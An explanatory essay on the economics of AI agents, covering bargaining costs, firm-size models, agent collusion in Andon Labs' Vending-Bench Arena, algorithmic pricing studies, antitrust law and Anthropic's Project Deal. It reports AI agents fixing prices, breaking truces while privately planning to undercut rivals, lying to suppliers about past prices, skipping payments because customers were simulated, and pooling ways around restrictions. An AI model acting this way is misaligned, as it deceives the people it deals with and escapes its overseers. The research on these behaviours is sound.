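Suppose 200 households would each pay $3 a night for a bar to close its terrace early, and closing early would cost the bar $400. The households would pay up to $600 in total, so a deal is worth making. But if working out the terms costs $2 per household, that adds $400, and the total cost of $800 is too high for a deal. If AI agents could do the same work for 10 cents per household, the deal would leave a surplus of $180.

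Cosmos Institute's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* suggests that AI agents could make many such deals possible. ARIA, a British public agency that funds research, hopes for something similar. In a programme thesis, Obadia (2026) imagines agents that represent people faithfully and can cheaply negotiate and check agreements for them.

Even if agents could exchange messages easily, they could still hide information. Each household's $3 makes little difference to whether the deal goes through, so its agent could claim that the noise does not bother the household and leave the others to pay. If every agent does this, the terrace stays open. Easier negotiation also does not settle who should pay whom. If the households have a legal right to quiet, the bar would have to pay them at least $600 to stay open, which is more than it would gain. The terrace closes early in either case, but the households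 are $400 better off if they have that right.

When bargaining takes too much time or money, people often join an organisation and follow instructions instead. Coase used this in 1937 to explain why firms exist. But the more people work together in an organisation, the more time they spend keeping one another informed. AI could make both contracts and organisations cheaper, so we cannot predict from cheaper bargaining alone whether firms will grow or shrink.

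Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *The Economics of Intelligence*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute, argue that the economy will change most when AI agents become good at working together, and that skill at separate tasks is not enough. Their technical paper, *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), sets out the model. It separates competence, which is how well agents do their tasks, from coordination, which is how well they work with others. In its main example, output per worker in a firm of *m* workers is

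*L* × e^(1.75*m* / (1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)^(*y* − 1)

where *L* is the firm's competence and *y* is its average coordination score. The middle term rises as workers divide up the work, but levels off. The last term falls with size if *y* is below 1, because colleagues take up more attention than their help is worth. Output per worker is highest when

*m* = 1.75 / (1 − *y*) − 1

Competence does not appear in this second formula. If every worker became twice as good at every task, firms would produce twice as much, and the best size would stay the same. But better coordination changes the best size a lot.

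| Coordination score | Best number of workers |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 |
| 0.90 | 16 or 17 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| 0.999 | 1,749 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

At a score of 1, firms no longer have a maximum size, and a larger firm always produces more per worker than a smaller one. Imas and colleagues call agents above this level "supercooperative". AI agents could conceivably reach it because copies of one model can pass on everything they know and need not have careers to protect. In the model, one giant firm of AI agents can then suddenly replace many smaller ones, with its size limited by demand for its product. If the agents later become more competent, the firm shrinks again, because fewer of them can supply the whole market.

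Below the threshold, teams of people can outperform an AI that is better than the average person. In the example, a coder who scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing has a competence of 1.8 when working alone, and so does a writer with the opposite scores. A firm with equal numbers of both has a competence of 5.

Today's agents seem well below the threshold. Imas and colleagues cite research from 2025 in which teams of language-model agents failed on 41 to 87 percent of tasks, often because they lost information when passing work along or failed to check it. In another study, adding agents made performance 39 to 70 percent worse on tasks that required step-by-step planning. Newer systems run thousands of agents on hard mathematical problems, but OpenAI researchers cited in the paper say it is still difficult to get agents to divide the work instead of each working alone. In a post about the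 project, Imas recommends watching coordination more closely, since most benchmarks do not measure it.

Imas and colleagues present the formula as an illustration, so its numbers don't predict how large real firms will become. The model also assumes that firms break even and that no newcomer could enter and make a profit. A real firm that had absorbed its competitors might raise prices and keep newcomers out, so customers might be worse off even though the waste of rivalry was gone.

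### Who is party to the agreement

An agreement between agents benefits the people they represent only if the agents pass the gains on. Obadia's faithful representatives would do so by design, but a user who cannot follow thousands of negotiations has little way of checking that they do. An agent might settle for less than it could get because a quick deal makes it look efficient, or because its developer earns a fee on every sale.

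Agents can also cooperate in ways that serve none of the people who gave them their tasks. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes agents, apparently OpenAI's, that used an obscure German wiki to pool answers and share ways around their restrictions without being asked. A related worry is that agents that set prices might cooperate to keep them high, though in that case the agents' owners would profit.

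Even perfectly loyal agents can make an agreement that harms outsiders. Suppose the prize is the water in a river, which is worth 100 to A and B together, and the villages downstream would lose 150 without it. If the villages could join the talks, they could pay A and B between 100 and 150 to leave the water alone, and everyone would be better off than if A and B took it. If they cannot join, A and B take the water and split it 60 to 40. Under Fearon's model, this outcome is a success because A and B did not fight.

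Taking part in negotiations does little for a party that has no leverage. In the opening example, B can insist on at least 30 because it would expect to get that much by fighting. If its chance of winning were only 5 percent, it would expect to lose 5 by fighting and would have to accept whatever A offered, even nothing. People whose work AI no longer needs could be in this position, as in Mohseni's model of bargaining between people and an AI.

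Votes and legal rights give people a say even when they could not win a fight or withhold anything valuable, but these protections might not last. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores a future in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. Carvalho considers this outcome unlikely but very bad, and thinks AI might instead bring great abundance and freedom.

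Assadi's definition of a chosen future depends only on what the dominant actors could have agreed on, so not everyone needs to have a say. Humanity counts as choosing if "some group of humans" once decided what goals to give the AIs in charge. A few governments and companies could therefore prevent an evolutionary future by dividing the world among themselves, even if most people would have rejected the terms.

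## Price wars, collusion and broken agreements in tests of AI agents

Shoppers have no say in price agreements between sellers, and they are better off when these agreements fail. Such agreements often fail because each seller can gain by charging slightly less than the others. In tests during 2026, AI agents proposed, joined and broke price agreements, though some of the newest models refused to take part.

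### Why a price floor is hard to keep

In July 2026, three AI agents ran competing vending machines in a simulation called Vending-Bench Arena. The agents paid $1.50 each for some of their drinks. One agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, proposed that nobody sell these drinks for less than $2.15, then charged $2.14, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed.

Suppose three sellers share 300 buyers in each round, and every buyer takes the lowest price. Andon Labs, which runs the simulation, reports in its post *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) that the simulated customers almost always choose the cheapest option. If all three sellers charge $2.15, each sells 100 drinks at a profit of 65 cents and earns $65. If one seller cuts its price to $2.14, it sells all 300 drinks and earns $192.

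The cheat earns this only once if the others respond by cutting their prices to $1.50, after which nobody makes a profit. Let *δ* be what a dollar earned next round is worth to a seller now. It is below 1 if the seller is impatient or the market might close. Keeping the deal is then worth

65 + 65*δ* + 65*δ*² + … = 65 / (1 − *δ*)

This is at least 192 when *δ* is at least 1 − 65/192, or about 0.66. So the deal holds only if next round's profit counts for at least about two thirds as much as this round's. With more sellers, each has a smaller share to lose, so future profit has to count for more.

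| Sellers | Profit per round from keeping the deal | Profit from cheating once | Lowest *δ* at which the deal holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $97.50 | $192 | 0.49 |
| 3 | $65 | $192 | 0.66 |
| 5 | $39 | $192 | 0.80 |
| 10 | $19.50 | $192 | 0.90 |

Slow detection also weakens the deal. If the other two sellers take two rounds to respond to a price cut, the cheating seller earns $192 twice, and *δ* must be at least 0.81. Sellers who want to keep prices high therefore benefit from seeing one another's prices immediately.

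The punishment doesn't have to last forever. If *δ* is 0.9, three rounds without profit cost a cheat more than it gained, and the sellers can then return to $2.15. But the threat of punishment only works if there are later rounds. If everyone knows that the game ends on day 365, nobody has a reason to keep to the price floor that day. Threatening to abandon the floor on day 365 therefore deters nobody on day 364, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. Agents in a simulation of exactly one year know their last day of business, which shops rarely do.

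### Cartels in the Vending-Bench Arena

Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents, also has a single-player version of the simulation. The model starts with $500 and, over a simulated year, negotiates with suppliers, sets prices and deals with customers, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Its score is its final bank balance. In the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another, trade goods and send money.

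In February 2026, Andon Labs tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 against other AI models, Futurism reported. According to Claude World, a website about Anthropic's models, Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its rivals, one of them an older Claude model, into a cartel to keep prices up. They were to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. When the rivals accepted, Opus 4.6 wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!"

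Opus 4.8, which Andon Labs tested in May, fixed prices less often than earlier Claude models. In one game it considered whether a rival might report it for collusion, decided the rules did not forbid coordination, and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 percent. It also threatened rivals with a price war if they undercut the agreed prices, which is the punishment that sustains the deal in the calculation above. Another time it rejected a similar deal as "risky and probably against the rules". Andon Labs thinks Opus 4.8 refused such deals mainly out of fear of the consequences, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had given ethical reasons.

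Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers five games in June between Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Fable 5 proposed every cartel and finished behind both other models. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to collude, while GPT-5.5 never did. A single refusal can matter a lot if buyers take the lowest price, because two sellers who agree on $2.15 will sell nothing while a third has drinks in stock at $2.10.

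Fable 5 called price fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same game it considered proposing price fixing under the name "market stabilization". It also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices.

### Broken truces in July

In the July games, Claude Opus 5 played against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The agents knew their rivals were AIs, but each went by a human name, so none could tell which model it was dealing with.

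After GPT-5.6 Sol undercut its own price floor, Opus 5 accused it of manipulation and cut its prices too. GPT-5.6 Sol then asked the simulated management to punish Opus 5. Opus 5 proposed that each agent sell different products, which would have ended the competition between them without a price floor. It also offered a truce in the price war while planning, in its private log, to keep undercutting the others on the most profitable items.

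TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Andon Labs counted 11 truces broken by Opus 5, two by GPT-5.6 Sol and one by Kimi K3. TechFeed adds that Opus 5 abandoned one agreement with Kimi K3 and did not tell it for a week, while both of Kimi K3's rivals were undercutting it. An agent that keeps to an agreement after the others have dropped it loses customers as well as the benefits of the deal.

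Some press reports overstated Opus 5's result in the competition. TechRepublic and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) both gave it as $11,182, but the leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* shows that this was its average over five games played alone. TechFeed reports that Opus 5 finished the Arena with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400 and ahead of Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

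Opus 5 broke the most truces but did not win. It also saved little by neglecting its customers. It paid them $8.54 in refunds over six games, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still finished first. These results are evidence against the idea that the least restrained agent always wins, but GPT-5.6 Sol had also broken agreements, and it may have been better at running a business.

### Models that refused to collude

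By September, the newest models had stopped forming cartels. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports four Arena games among the three models in its title, and none of the models colluded. Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games, but its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time.

The three September models finished with an average of about $26,600, about 50% more than the three in July, which shows that agents can make good money in this market without fixing prices. It does not show that sellers do better without cartels, because the September models may have been better at finding cheap suppliers or keeping their machines stocked.

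All three models still lied to suppliers. Opus 5.5, for example, multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those lower amounts. So a model may stop colluding with rivals without becoming honest with everyone else. Shoppers can gain from such a lie if the seller passes on the discount, although the supplier loses.

### How the rules of the Arena shaped the results

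TechRepublic describes the agents' mission as making more money than the other models, which differs from making as much money as possible. If all three sellers keep to the $2.15 floor, each earns $65 and none gets ahead. An agent that aims only to beat the others gains nothing from the deal, but one round of cheating puts it $192 ahead. The instruction therefore encourages agents to break agreements, and might also encourage them to propose agreements they intend to break.

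*Andon Labs*, a page of notes on Anthropic's safety documents, describes how an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, was given a prompt that threatened to shut down agents that performed poorly. A shop owner's pricing agent would normally have no such reason to seek a high rank, so agents may betray one another more often in the Arena than they would in an ordinary market.

The management also never intervened. Agents could complain to it in July, but every complaint received the same automatic reply, which said that the report "may or may not be acted upon". If an inspector had a 5 percent chance of catching the cartel each round, a fine of $1,300 per member would, on average, have cancelled each member's $65 profit. Opus 4.8 turned down collusion when it expected punishment, which suggests that real enforcement would deter at least some agents.

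Many of the agents knew they were in a simulation, which could bias the results either way. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway", and might have behaved better with real customers. But agents that suspect a safety test may behave better than they would in real business. According to TechFeed, Andon Labs' chief executive, Lukas Petersson, argues that nobody has shown that models can tell a benchmark from real work as reliably as people can tell a video game from real life.

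Comparisons between models are uncertain because the number of games is small. In other business simulations, Andon Labs found that Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If both models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least this large would still appear about one time in ten. Four games without a cartel are also weak evidence, since a group of models with a 50% chance of colluding in each game would avoid it in all four one time in sixteen. The thirty or so refusals by Opus 5.5 are stronger evidence, because each was a decision about a possible deal.

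Andon Labs has begun to test agents in real business with *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which AIs think of their own business ideas and compete to make the most profit. The early results provide little evidence about competition, because the agents have hardly any customers to compete for. Eight of the businesses listed, including a same-day printer of funeral programmes, had each lost money and made no more than four sales.

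### High prices without any messages

In 2020 the economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello published simulations in which pricing programs learned to charge more than competitive prices, even though they could not communicate. The programs used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. If one program cut its price, the other cut its own for a while, and both then returned to the higher level. Later research found that such results depend heavily on how the programs experiment with prices, how alike they are and how the market works.

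In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found similar behaviour in language models, which did not need long training in the market first. Small changes in the wording of the instructions greatly affected the prices the models charged.

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) examined which features of an agent's design lead to high prices in two kinds of market. In one, the sellers offer identical goods and the cheapest seller makes every sale, as in the vending example. In the other, the goods differ, so a seller can charge more than its rival and still keep some customers.

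The tests used two main kinds of agents, called full-history agents and summary agents here. Full-history agents named a price every round after reading the full record of recent rounds, including their rivals' prices. Summary agents saw only a summary of their own past results. Every 25 or 50 rounds, they assigned probabilities to different prices, and a program used these to draw each round's price. Both kinds could write notes for their own later use.

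In the market for identical goods, two full-history agents kept prices far above cost, while two summary agents drove them down almost to cost. Bichler and colleagues measured who received how much of the surplus, which is the difference between what the goods are worth to buyers and what they cost to supply.

| Sellers | Share of the surplus that buyers kept |
|---|---|
| Two full-history agents | 15% |
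| A summary agent against an older kind of learning program | 72–84% |
| Two summary agents | 95% |

If a drink costs $1.50 to supply and is worth $2.50 to every buyer, the surplus is $1. Buyers get 15 percent of it at a price of $2.35 and 95 percent at a price of $1.55. In this market, high prices only move money from buyers to sellers, because everyone still buys. When goods differ, high prices also drive some buyers away. In tests with differing goods, full-history agents' pricing lost about 13 percent of the total benefit that competitive prices would have produced, compared with less than 1 percent for summary agents.

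### What an agent can see

The two kinds of agent differed in several ways, so Bichler and colleagues changed the features of the full-history agents separately, with five runs for each change. They ran these tests in the market with differing goods and scored prices on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the price that maximizes the sellers' combined earnings. Ordinary full-history agents scored about 1. Making them choose probabilities instead of a single price barely changed the score. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved it, as did replacing the full record with a summary. The complete summary design, with updates every 50 rounds, lowered it to 0.13.

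This fits the reasoning about the price floor, in which a deal is easier to keep when sellers can see cheating at once. The agents' notes fit it too. Full-history agents mentioned matters such as avoiding a price war or restoring a high price in 94 percent of their notes, and they sometimes rejected a profitable price cut because it might lead the rival to lower its prices later. Summary agents mentioned such matters in only 34 percent of theirs. Bichler and colleagues warn that such notes may not reveal the real causes of an agent's choices.

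The same model can therefore compete or collude, producing something close to a price war or a monopoly, depending on what its owner lets it see and how often it sets a price. A single test under one set of instructions is weak evidence of how the model will behave in another market.

Hiding prices does not always protect buyers either. Bichler and colleagues paired a full-history agent with an agent that received a summary but could update its prices every round. When the second agent could see its rival's price, both settled near the highest price allowed, 0.36 in the experiment's units. The second agent undercut its rival by one step in about a third of the last 100 rounds, taking the whole market each time, and earned 66 percent of the profit. When it could not see its rival's price, the average price fell to 0.26. This was still well above the competitive level, because the agent had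 learned from its own sales that high prices were profitable.

Adding sellers did not reliably lower prices, although the table at the start suggests it should. Three full-history agents kept undercutting one another and then restoring a high price, with an average of 0.26 near the end. Four such agents reached the maximum of 0.36 in round 74 and stayed there. Markets with three agents of different kinds ended near the competitive level. Each of these markets was run only once, so a repeat might have gone differently.

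### Why sellers would adopt such agents

A shop would want a language-model agent only if it earned more than cheaper software. Bichler and colleagues therefore tested seven older learning programs against one another, and nearly all pairings ended near the competitive price. But programs that learned only from their own profits typically took hundreds of thousands of rounds to get near that price, and some took millions.

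When summary agents played four of the older programs for 2,000 rounds, they earned 71 to 72 percent of the total profit, mostly by undercutting rivals that had not yet learned to lower their prices. A seller may therefore adopt an AI agent because it competes harder. Once its rivals adopt agents too, buyers might get either the low prices that two summary agents produce or the high prices that two full-history agents produce.

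Full-history agents had less of an advantage against programs that learn quickly. One such program kept its price a step or two below the agent's high price and took 71 percent of the profit over 300 rounds. The agent gave up its high price after about 200 rounds.

A full-history agent raised prices even when its competitor was a very simple program. The program raised its price by one step after a round with a sale and lowered it by one step after a round without one. From the third round, the agent matched the program's price exactly. The two then split the customers, so the program made a sale every round and kept raising its price. By round 21, both were charging the maximum.

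### Real markets and antitrust law

Field evidence on pricing software mostly concerns simpler programs than today's agents. The economists Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu studied German petrol stations, where such software became widely available in 2017. In markets with two stations, profit margins rose only if both had adopted the software. Margins did not rise at stations with no nearby competitor. This suggests that the software weakened competition and did not just help stations predict demand. The study's main weakness is that the economists had to infer from changes in pricing behaviour which stations used the software.

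American law distinguishes agreements on prices from prices that merely stay high. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the country's main antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade, including agreements between competitors to fix prices or divide up a market. In July, Opus 5 rejected one price floor because the floor might violate this law. Opus 5's proposal that the agents sell different products could also have violated it.

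Price fixing is illegal even when software carries it out. In 2015 the United States Department of Justice charged David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, with agreeing on prices with other sellers and writing code to apply them, and he agreed to plead guilty. If two shops told their agents to agree on a price by email, the case against them would be much the same. It is less clear how a court would treat owners who asked only for high profits and did not know that their agents had made a deal.

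More recent cases concern competitors that share one pricing program. In 2024, the Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents, alleging that landlords used the software to share confidential information and avoid competing. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using competitors' current private data to recommend rents. A California law that took effect in January 2026 forbids businesses from using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and from coercing others into adopting its recommended prices.

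These rules fit the cartels arranged by email in the Arena better than the experiments by Bichler and colleagues, who avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning. American courts generally do not consider sellers to have an agreement if they only watch and respond to one another's public prices. The program that raised its price after every sale had no way to make an agreement, yet buyers still paid the highest price the market allowed.

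## How better agents win better results for their users

In the price-fixing tests, AI agents sold to simple simulated buyers that mostly looked for the lowest price. Once buyers use agents too, the price may also depend on which side has the better agent. Someone with a weak agent, or none, could then repeatedly lose money in negotiations even if no seller breaks the law.

Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, use the term in their title for differences in power and results that arise because people have unequal access to agents, or agents of unequal quality or number. They divide it into three dimensions:

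- Availability is whether a person can get an agent and use it. Someone may live where no company offers one, or be unable to afford it or use it in their own language.
- Quality covers how well an agent reasons, how fast and reliable it is, how it tends to behave, and which other systems it can reach.
- Quantity is how many agents a person can run at once.

Having more agents can partly make up for having worse ones, because several ordinary agents sometimes outperform one excellent agent. This works best when the agents differ, since near-identical copies mostly repeat one another's work. In politics, numbers alone might be enough, since an organisation with thousands of agents could flood a public consultation with submissions when most citizens write one letter each.

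### Why a delegate differs from a tool

Unlike a better washing machine, a better bargaining agent gets some of its user's gains at someone else's expense. Suppose a seller would accept $40 for a bicycle and a buyer would pay up to $80. Two equally good agents might settle on $60. If the seller switches to a better agent and gets $70, the extra $10 comes from the buyer. If the buyer then switches to the same agent, the price returns to $60, but both are now paying for better agents.

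Better agents can also create value by reaching deals that weaker agents miss. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) studied simulated bargaining in supply chains. The weakest models wasted about 9 percent of the possible gains from trade, partly because they failed to reach deals or made irrational ones, while the strongest wasted about 1 percent. But when the strongest models acted for buyers, they also took a larger share from sellers who could not wait, an advantage that weaker models failed to use. Better agents could therefore make trade more efficient but leave people who need money quickly with worse deals.

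### Project Deal

The best evidence about real people and real goods comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025 the company ran a week-long market among 69 employees in its San Francisco office, each with $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, what prices they wanted, and how their agent should bargain. The agents then advertised and haggled on Slack without consulting anyone. Afterwards the employees exchanged the goods, which included a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

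Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once, with the same people and belongings. In two, everyone's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. The participants did not know that the models varied. The real exchanges followed one of the all-Opus markets, which produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

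The table shows how much difference it made to have Opus instead of Haiku. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the models were equal. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

| Outcome | Difference with Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 more | 0.030 |
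| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 less | 0.015 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The price differences are large relative to the goods' median price of $12 and mean of about $20. In one case, the same buyer bought the same seller's broken folding bicycle for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

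The price estimates are less reliable than the number of deals, because they cover only completed sales and the agents chose their own trading partners. If Opus agents were better at finding eager buyers, the estimates overstate how well they bargained.

It is also unclear how many of the Opus users' extra deals added to total trade. The four markets produced 782 deals, with 186 in the real market and an average of 199 in the three that didn't count. Two of those three included Haiku agents, so the totals give no sign that weaker agents reduced trade. Opus users may have got some of their extra deals by reaching buyers and sellers before Haiku users did.

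Participants hardly noticed the difference. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave deals by Opus agents an average of 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their result from Opus and 11 preferred their result from Haiku. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

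A user sees the price an agent agreed to, but not the price a better agent would have got. People who cannot tell that their agent bargains badly have little reason to replace it, so competition between agent companies may not help them much. A less worrying explanation is that these participants cared more about which items they ended up with than about a couple of dollars. Anthropic did not design the experiment to test which explanation is right.

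The participants were also unusual in that they volunteered, worked for the company whose models they used, and traded with colleagues in a market that Anthropic had not made especially competitive. Strangers with more at stake might bargain harder and check their agents' results more carefully.

An earlier simulation also found that weaker agents got worse prices. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), language models bargained over cars, electronics and property. Compared with deals between two strong agents, buyers with weak agents paid 1 to 2 percent more, and sellers with weak agents received 7 to 14 percent less. The average price was about $1.4 million, so 2 percent came to nearly $30,000. The weakest models also sometimes spent more than their users had allowed, most often when the budget was small. These models are now old, so the exact percentages matter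 less than the direction of the effect.

### Whether good instructions can replace a good model

Some participants in Project Deal told their agents to bargain hard, but this had no statistically significant effect. Sellers who did this got about $6 more per item, mainly because they had asked for higher prices to begin with. Buyers who did this paid no less than others.

*Agentic Interactions* (Imas, Lee and Misra, 2026) found that when participants wrote their own instructions for buying and selling agents, the results varied at least as much as when people bargained with one another directly. Who had written the instructions often mattered more than what information the agents shared. The researchers call the ability to make an agent pursue one's goals "machine fluency" and suggest that it could become a new source of inequality.

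The difference may come from who wrote the instructions. In Project Deal, Claude asked everyone similar questions and Anthropic based the instructions on their answers. This may have hidden differences in how well people write for an AI. If so, a good interview could protect users who lack machine fluency. Project Deal also tested only whether aggressive instructions helped, not other ways to instruct an agent well.

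### Wages when agents compete for jobs

Agents may also sell their work. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) simulates a freelance platform where agents choose each round whether to bid for jobs or train to improve their skills. Clients see an agent's price and reputation but not its true skill. Good work improves an agent's reputation, which helps it win the next job.

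The agents had no minimum wage and no rent to pay, so they could bid very low. When the platform published the previous round's winning prices, agents undercut them. Across several versions of the market, winning bids averaged 71 percent of the client's budget when prices were secret and 61 percent when they were public. Agents also tended to train less.

In the experiments on price fixing, by contrast, agents kept prices higher when they could see their rivals' prices. The number of competitors may explain the difference, since two sellers can keep prices high more easily than many bidders. Clients benefit from cheaper work, but only if its quality doesn't fall. When Chiu and colleagues tied pay to quality, the average benefit to clients roughly doubled, from 0.31 to 0.66 on the simulation's scale.

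Chiu and colleagues also found that instructions affected market share. Agents told to assess their own skills, study their rivals and plan several rounds ahead won about 14 percent of the market each, compared with less than 10 percent for agents running on the same model with standard instructions.

### How parallel work concentrates jobs

An AI agent can take on many more jobs at once than a human freelancer can. In the simulation, when each agent could take more jobs, the agents with the best reputations won a much larger share of the work.

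Chiu and colleagues measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one member of a large group has everything. For *n* agents with amounts *x*₁ to *x*ₙ and an average of *m*,

Gini = (sum of |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| over all *i* and *j*) / (2*n*²*m*)

If four agents have 4, 8, 12 and 16 jobs, the differences between them sum to 80, counting each pair twice. The average is 10 jobs, so the Gini coefficient is 80 / (2 × 16 × 10) = 0.25. Twice the coefficient is roughly the average gap between two randomly chosen agents as a fraction of the average amount, so the gap here is about half the average.

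With one type of job, the Gini coefficient was 0.70, so the typical gap between two agents was about 1.4 times the average. With 64 types, it fell to 0.24, because each type had its own reputation scores and different agents could lead in different types. The agents in this test acted at random, so the concentration came from reputation and parallel work rather than clever strategy.

### A market that reduced inequality

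In *Diagon*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) found that a market made wealth more equal. They gave 25 agents the same starting money. The agents ran on five different models, and each had one of five skills, such as coding or data science. Each agent received tasks it could not do itself, so it had to hire others, and it could earn money by working for them.

After 24 rounds, the Gini coefficient for wealth was 0.33 in the market, compared with 0.42 when each agent did all its own tasks. The market also produced 58 percent more value per completed task after computing costs.

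The results of Diagon and the freelance simulation differ partly because the studies made different comparisons and measured different outcomes. Chiu and colleagues compared markets that had few types of job with markets that had many, and measured how evenly agents shared the work. Liu and colleagues compared agents with and without a market, and measured wealth. In the market, an agent could hire a specialist for a task it was bad at and keep part of the gain, while agents without a market had to do everything themselves.

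Diagon's agents also started with equal wealth and were split evenly across skills, which made it hard for a few to dominate early on. The freelance simulation became much more equal when agents could specialise. The studies suggest that gaps narrow when agents with different skills trade with each other, and widen when agents compete for one kind of work and the leader can take on nearly every job.

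Even when agents are equally rich, their owners can be unequal because some people own more agents than others. Suppose there are 25 equally rich agents, and one person owns 16 of them while nine people own one each. The Gini coefficient is 0 among the agents and 0.54 among the ten owners. Neither simulation included differences in how many agents each person owned.

In Diagon's market, the agent that posted a task judged the work and could pay as little as half the agreed price. Posting agents underpaid for 14 percent of the adequate work. When work was below that standard but not a complete failure, their payments had little relation to its quality. Agents that paid a larger share of the agreed price tended to end up richer, which suggests that a good reputation was valuable.

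Liu and colleagues' market normally removed the poorest agent and copied the richest every six rounds. When they made selection harsher by removing three agents every three rounds, the quality of work and the agents' wealth both fell sharply. One possible reason is that an agent that may soon be removed gains less from a good reputation, just as a seller that cares little about future profit gains less from keeping a price agreement.

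### Agents on the consumer's side

Firms already have better resources for bargaining than their customers do. In notes that the economist Tyler Cowen published in *The economics of agents* (2026), Patrick Collison, the head of the payments company Stripe, argues that personal agents could reduce this advantage. A company can have specialists study how to sell overpriced insurance at the end of a booking, while a customer considers the offer for only a few seconds. The customer's agent could compare the policy with others every time.

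NPR's *AI agents can save you money* (2026) describes a retired man in Houston whose Muse agent found that shirts he had bought were now on sale. The agent suggested how to ask for the difference, and he got $54.11 back. He said he would never have thought of asking. The agent also phoned companies to cancel one subscription and negotiate a lower price for another, which saved him about $500 a year. One satisfied user's experience does not show how much most people would save.

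Some of these savings come from other customers. Collison points out that people who forget to cancel subscriptions subsidise those who remember. Suppose 100 people use a streaming service and another 50 still pay for it because they have forgotten to cancel. Each active user costs the service $8 a month, forgotten accounts cost it nothing, and competition keeps the price at break-even.

| Forgetful customers with an agent that cancels | Paying customers | Monthly price |
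|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | $5.33 |
| Half | 125 | $6.40 |
| All | 100 | $8.00 |

If half of the forgetful customers get agents, those 25 people save $5.33 a month. The 25 without agents pay $1.07 more for a service they do not use, and active users pay the increase too. If everyone has an agent, nobody pays for an unused account, but people who were already careful lose their discount. Collison does not know who would gain or lose overall.

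Collison expects the largest effect to be on quality. If every buyer's agent researched each purchase for the equivalent of ten hours, a firm would gain more by improving its product and less by buying a prominent place in search results. This might not help small firms, since the agents could all choose the same product. The agents might instead spread purchases more widely by matching each buyer's tastes.

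The argument assumes that a personal agent acts in its user's interest. Collison thinks loyal agents will win customers, but users in Project Deal had trouble telling when their agent was weak, and a disloyal one might be just as hard to detect. Agents also need personal data to work well. The man in Houston had to give Meta access to his inbox, but he refused to connect his bank account.

Firms can also refuse to deal with agents. In September, Amazon blocked Meta's AI assistant, Muse, from shopping on its site, citing security, privacy and transparency (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). According to NPR, the bank Wells Fargo reserves the right to block AI tools and holds customers responsible for anything an agent does with their login details.

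Pattison, Boulos and colleagues argue in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) that people should normally be able to use an agent wherever they may act themselves. A website could still restrict agents to prevent a specific harm, such as overloading its servers, but would have to use the mildest effective measure. They expect agents to offer ordinary people some of the help that the wealthy now get from lawyers, brokers and personal assistants. Someone who could never afford a lawyer gains more from an adequate legal agent than someone who already has a lawyer.

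AI might also narrow skill gaps at work. Sharp and colleagues cite several studies in which AI tools raised the productivity of less experienced workers. They doubt this will continue once agents do whole jobs with little human help, because firms may then have less need for inexperienced workers. The effect on pay across the economy would depend on much more than the quality of each worker's agent.

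### How long an advantage lasts

Good agents are getting cheaper quickly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of performance on AI tests has been falling by a factor of five to ten each year. At that rate, work that costs $100 today would cost $10 to $20 in a year and $1 to $4 in two. But the most advanced models have often cost more to run than earlier ones, so the best agent available may remain expensive.

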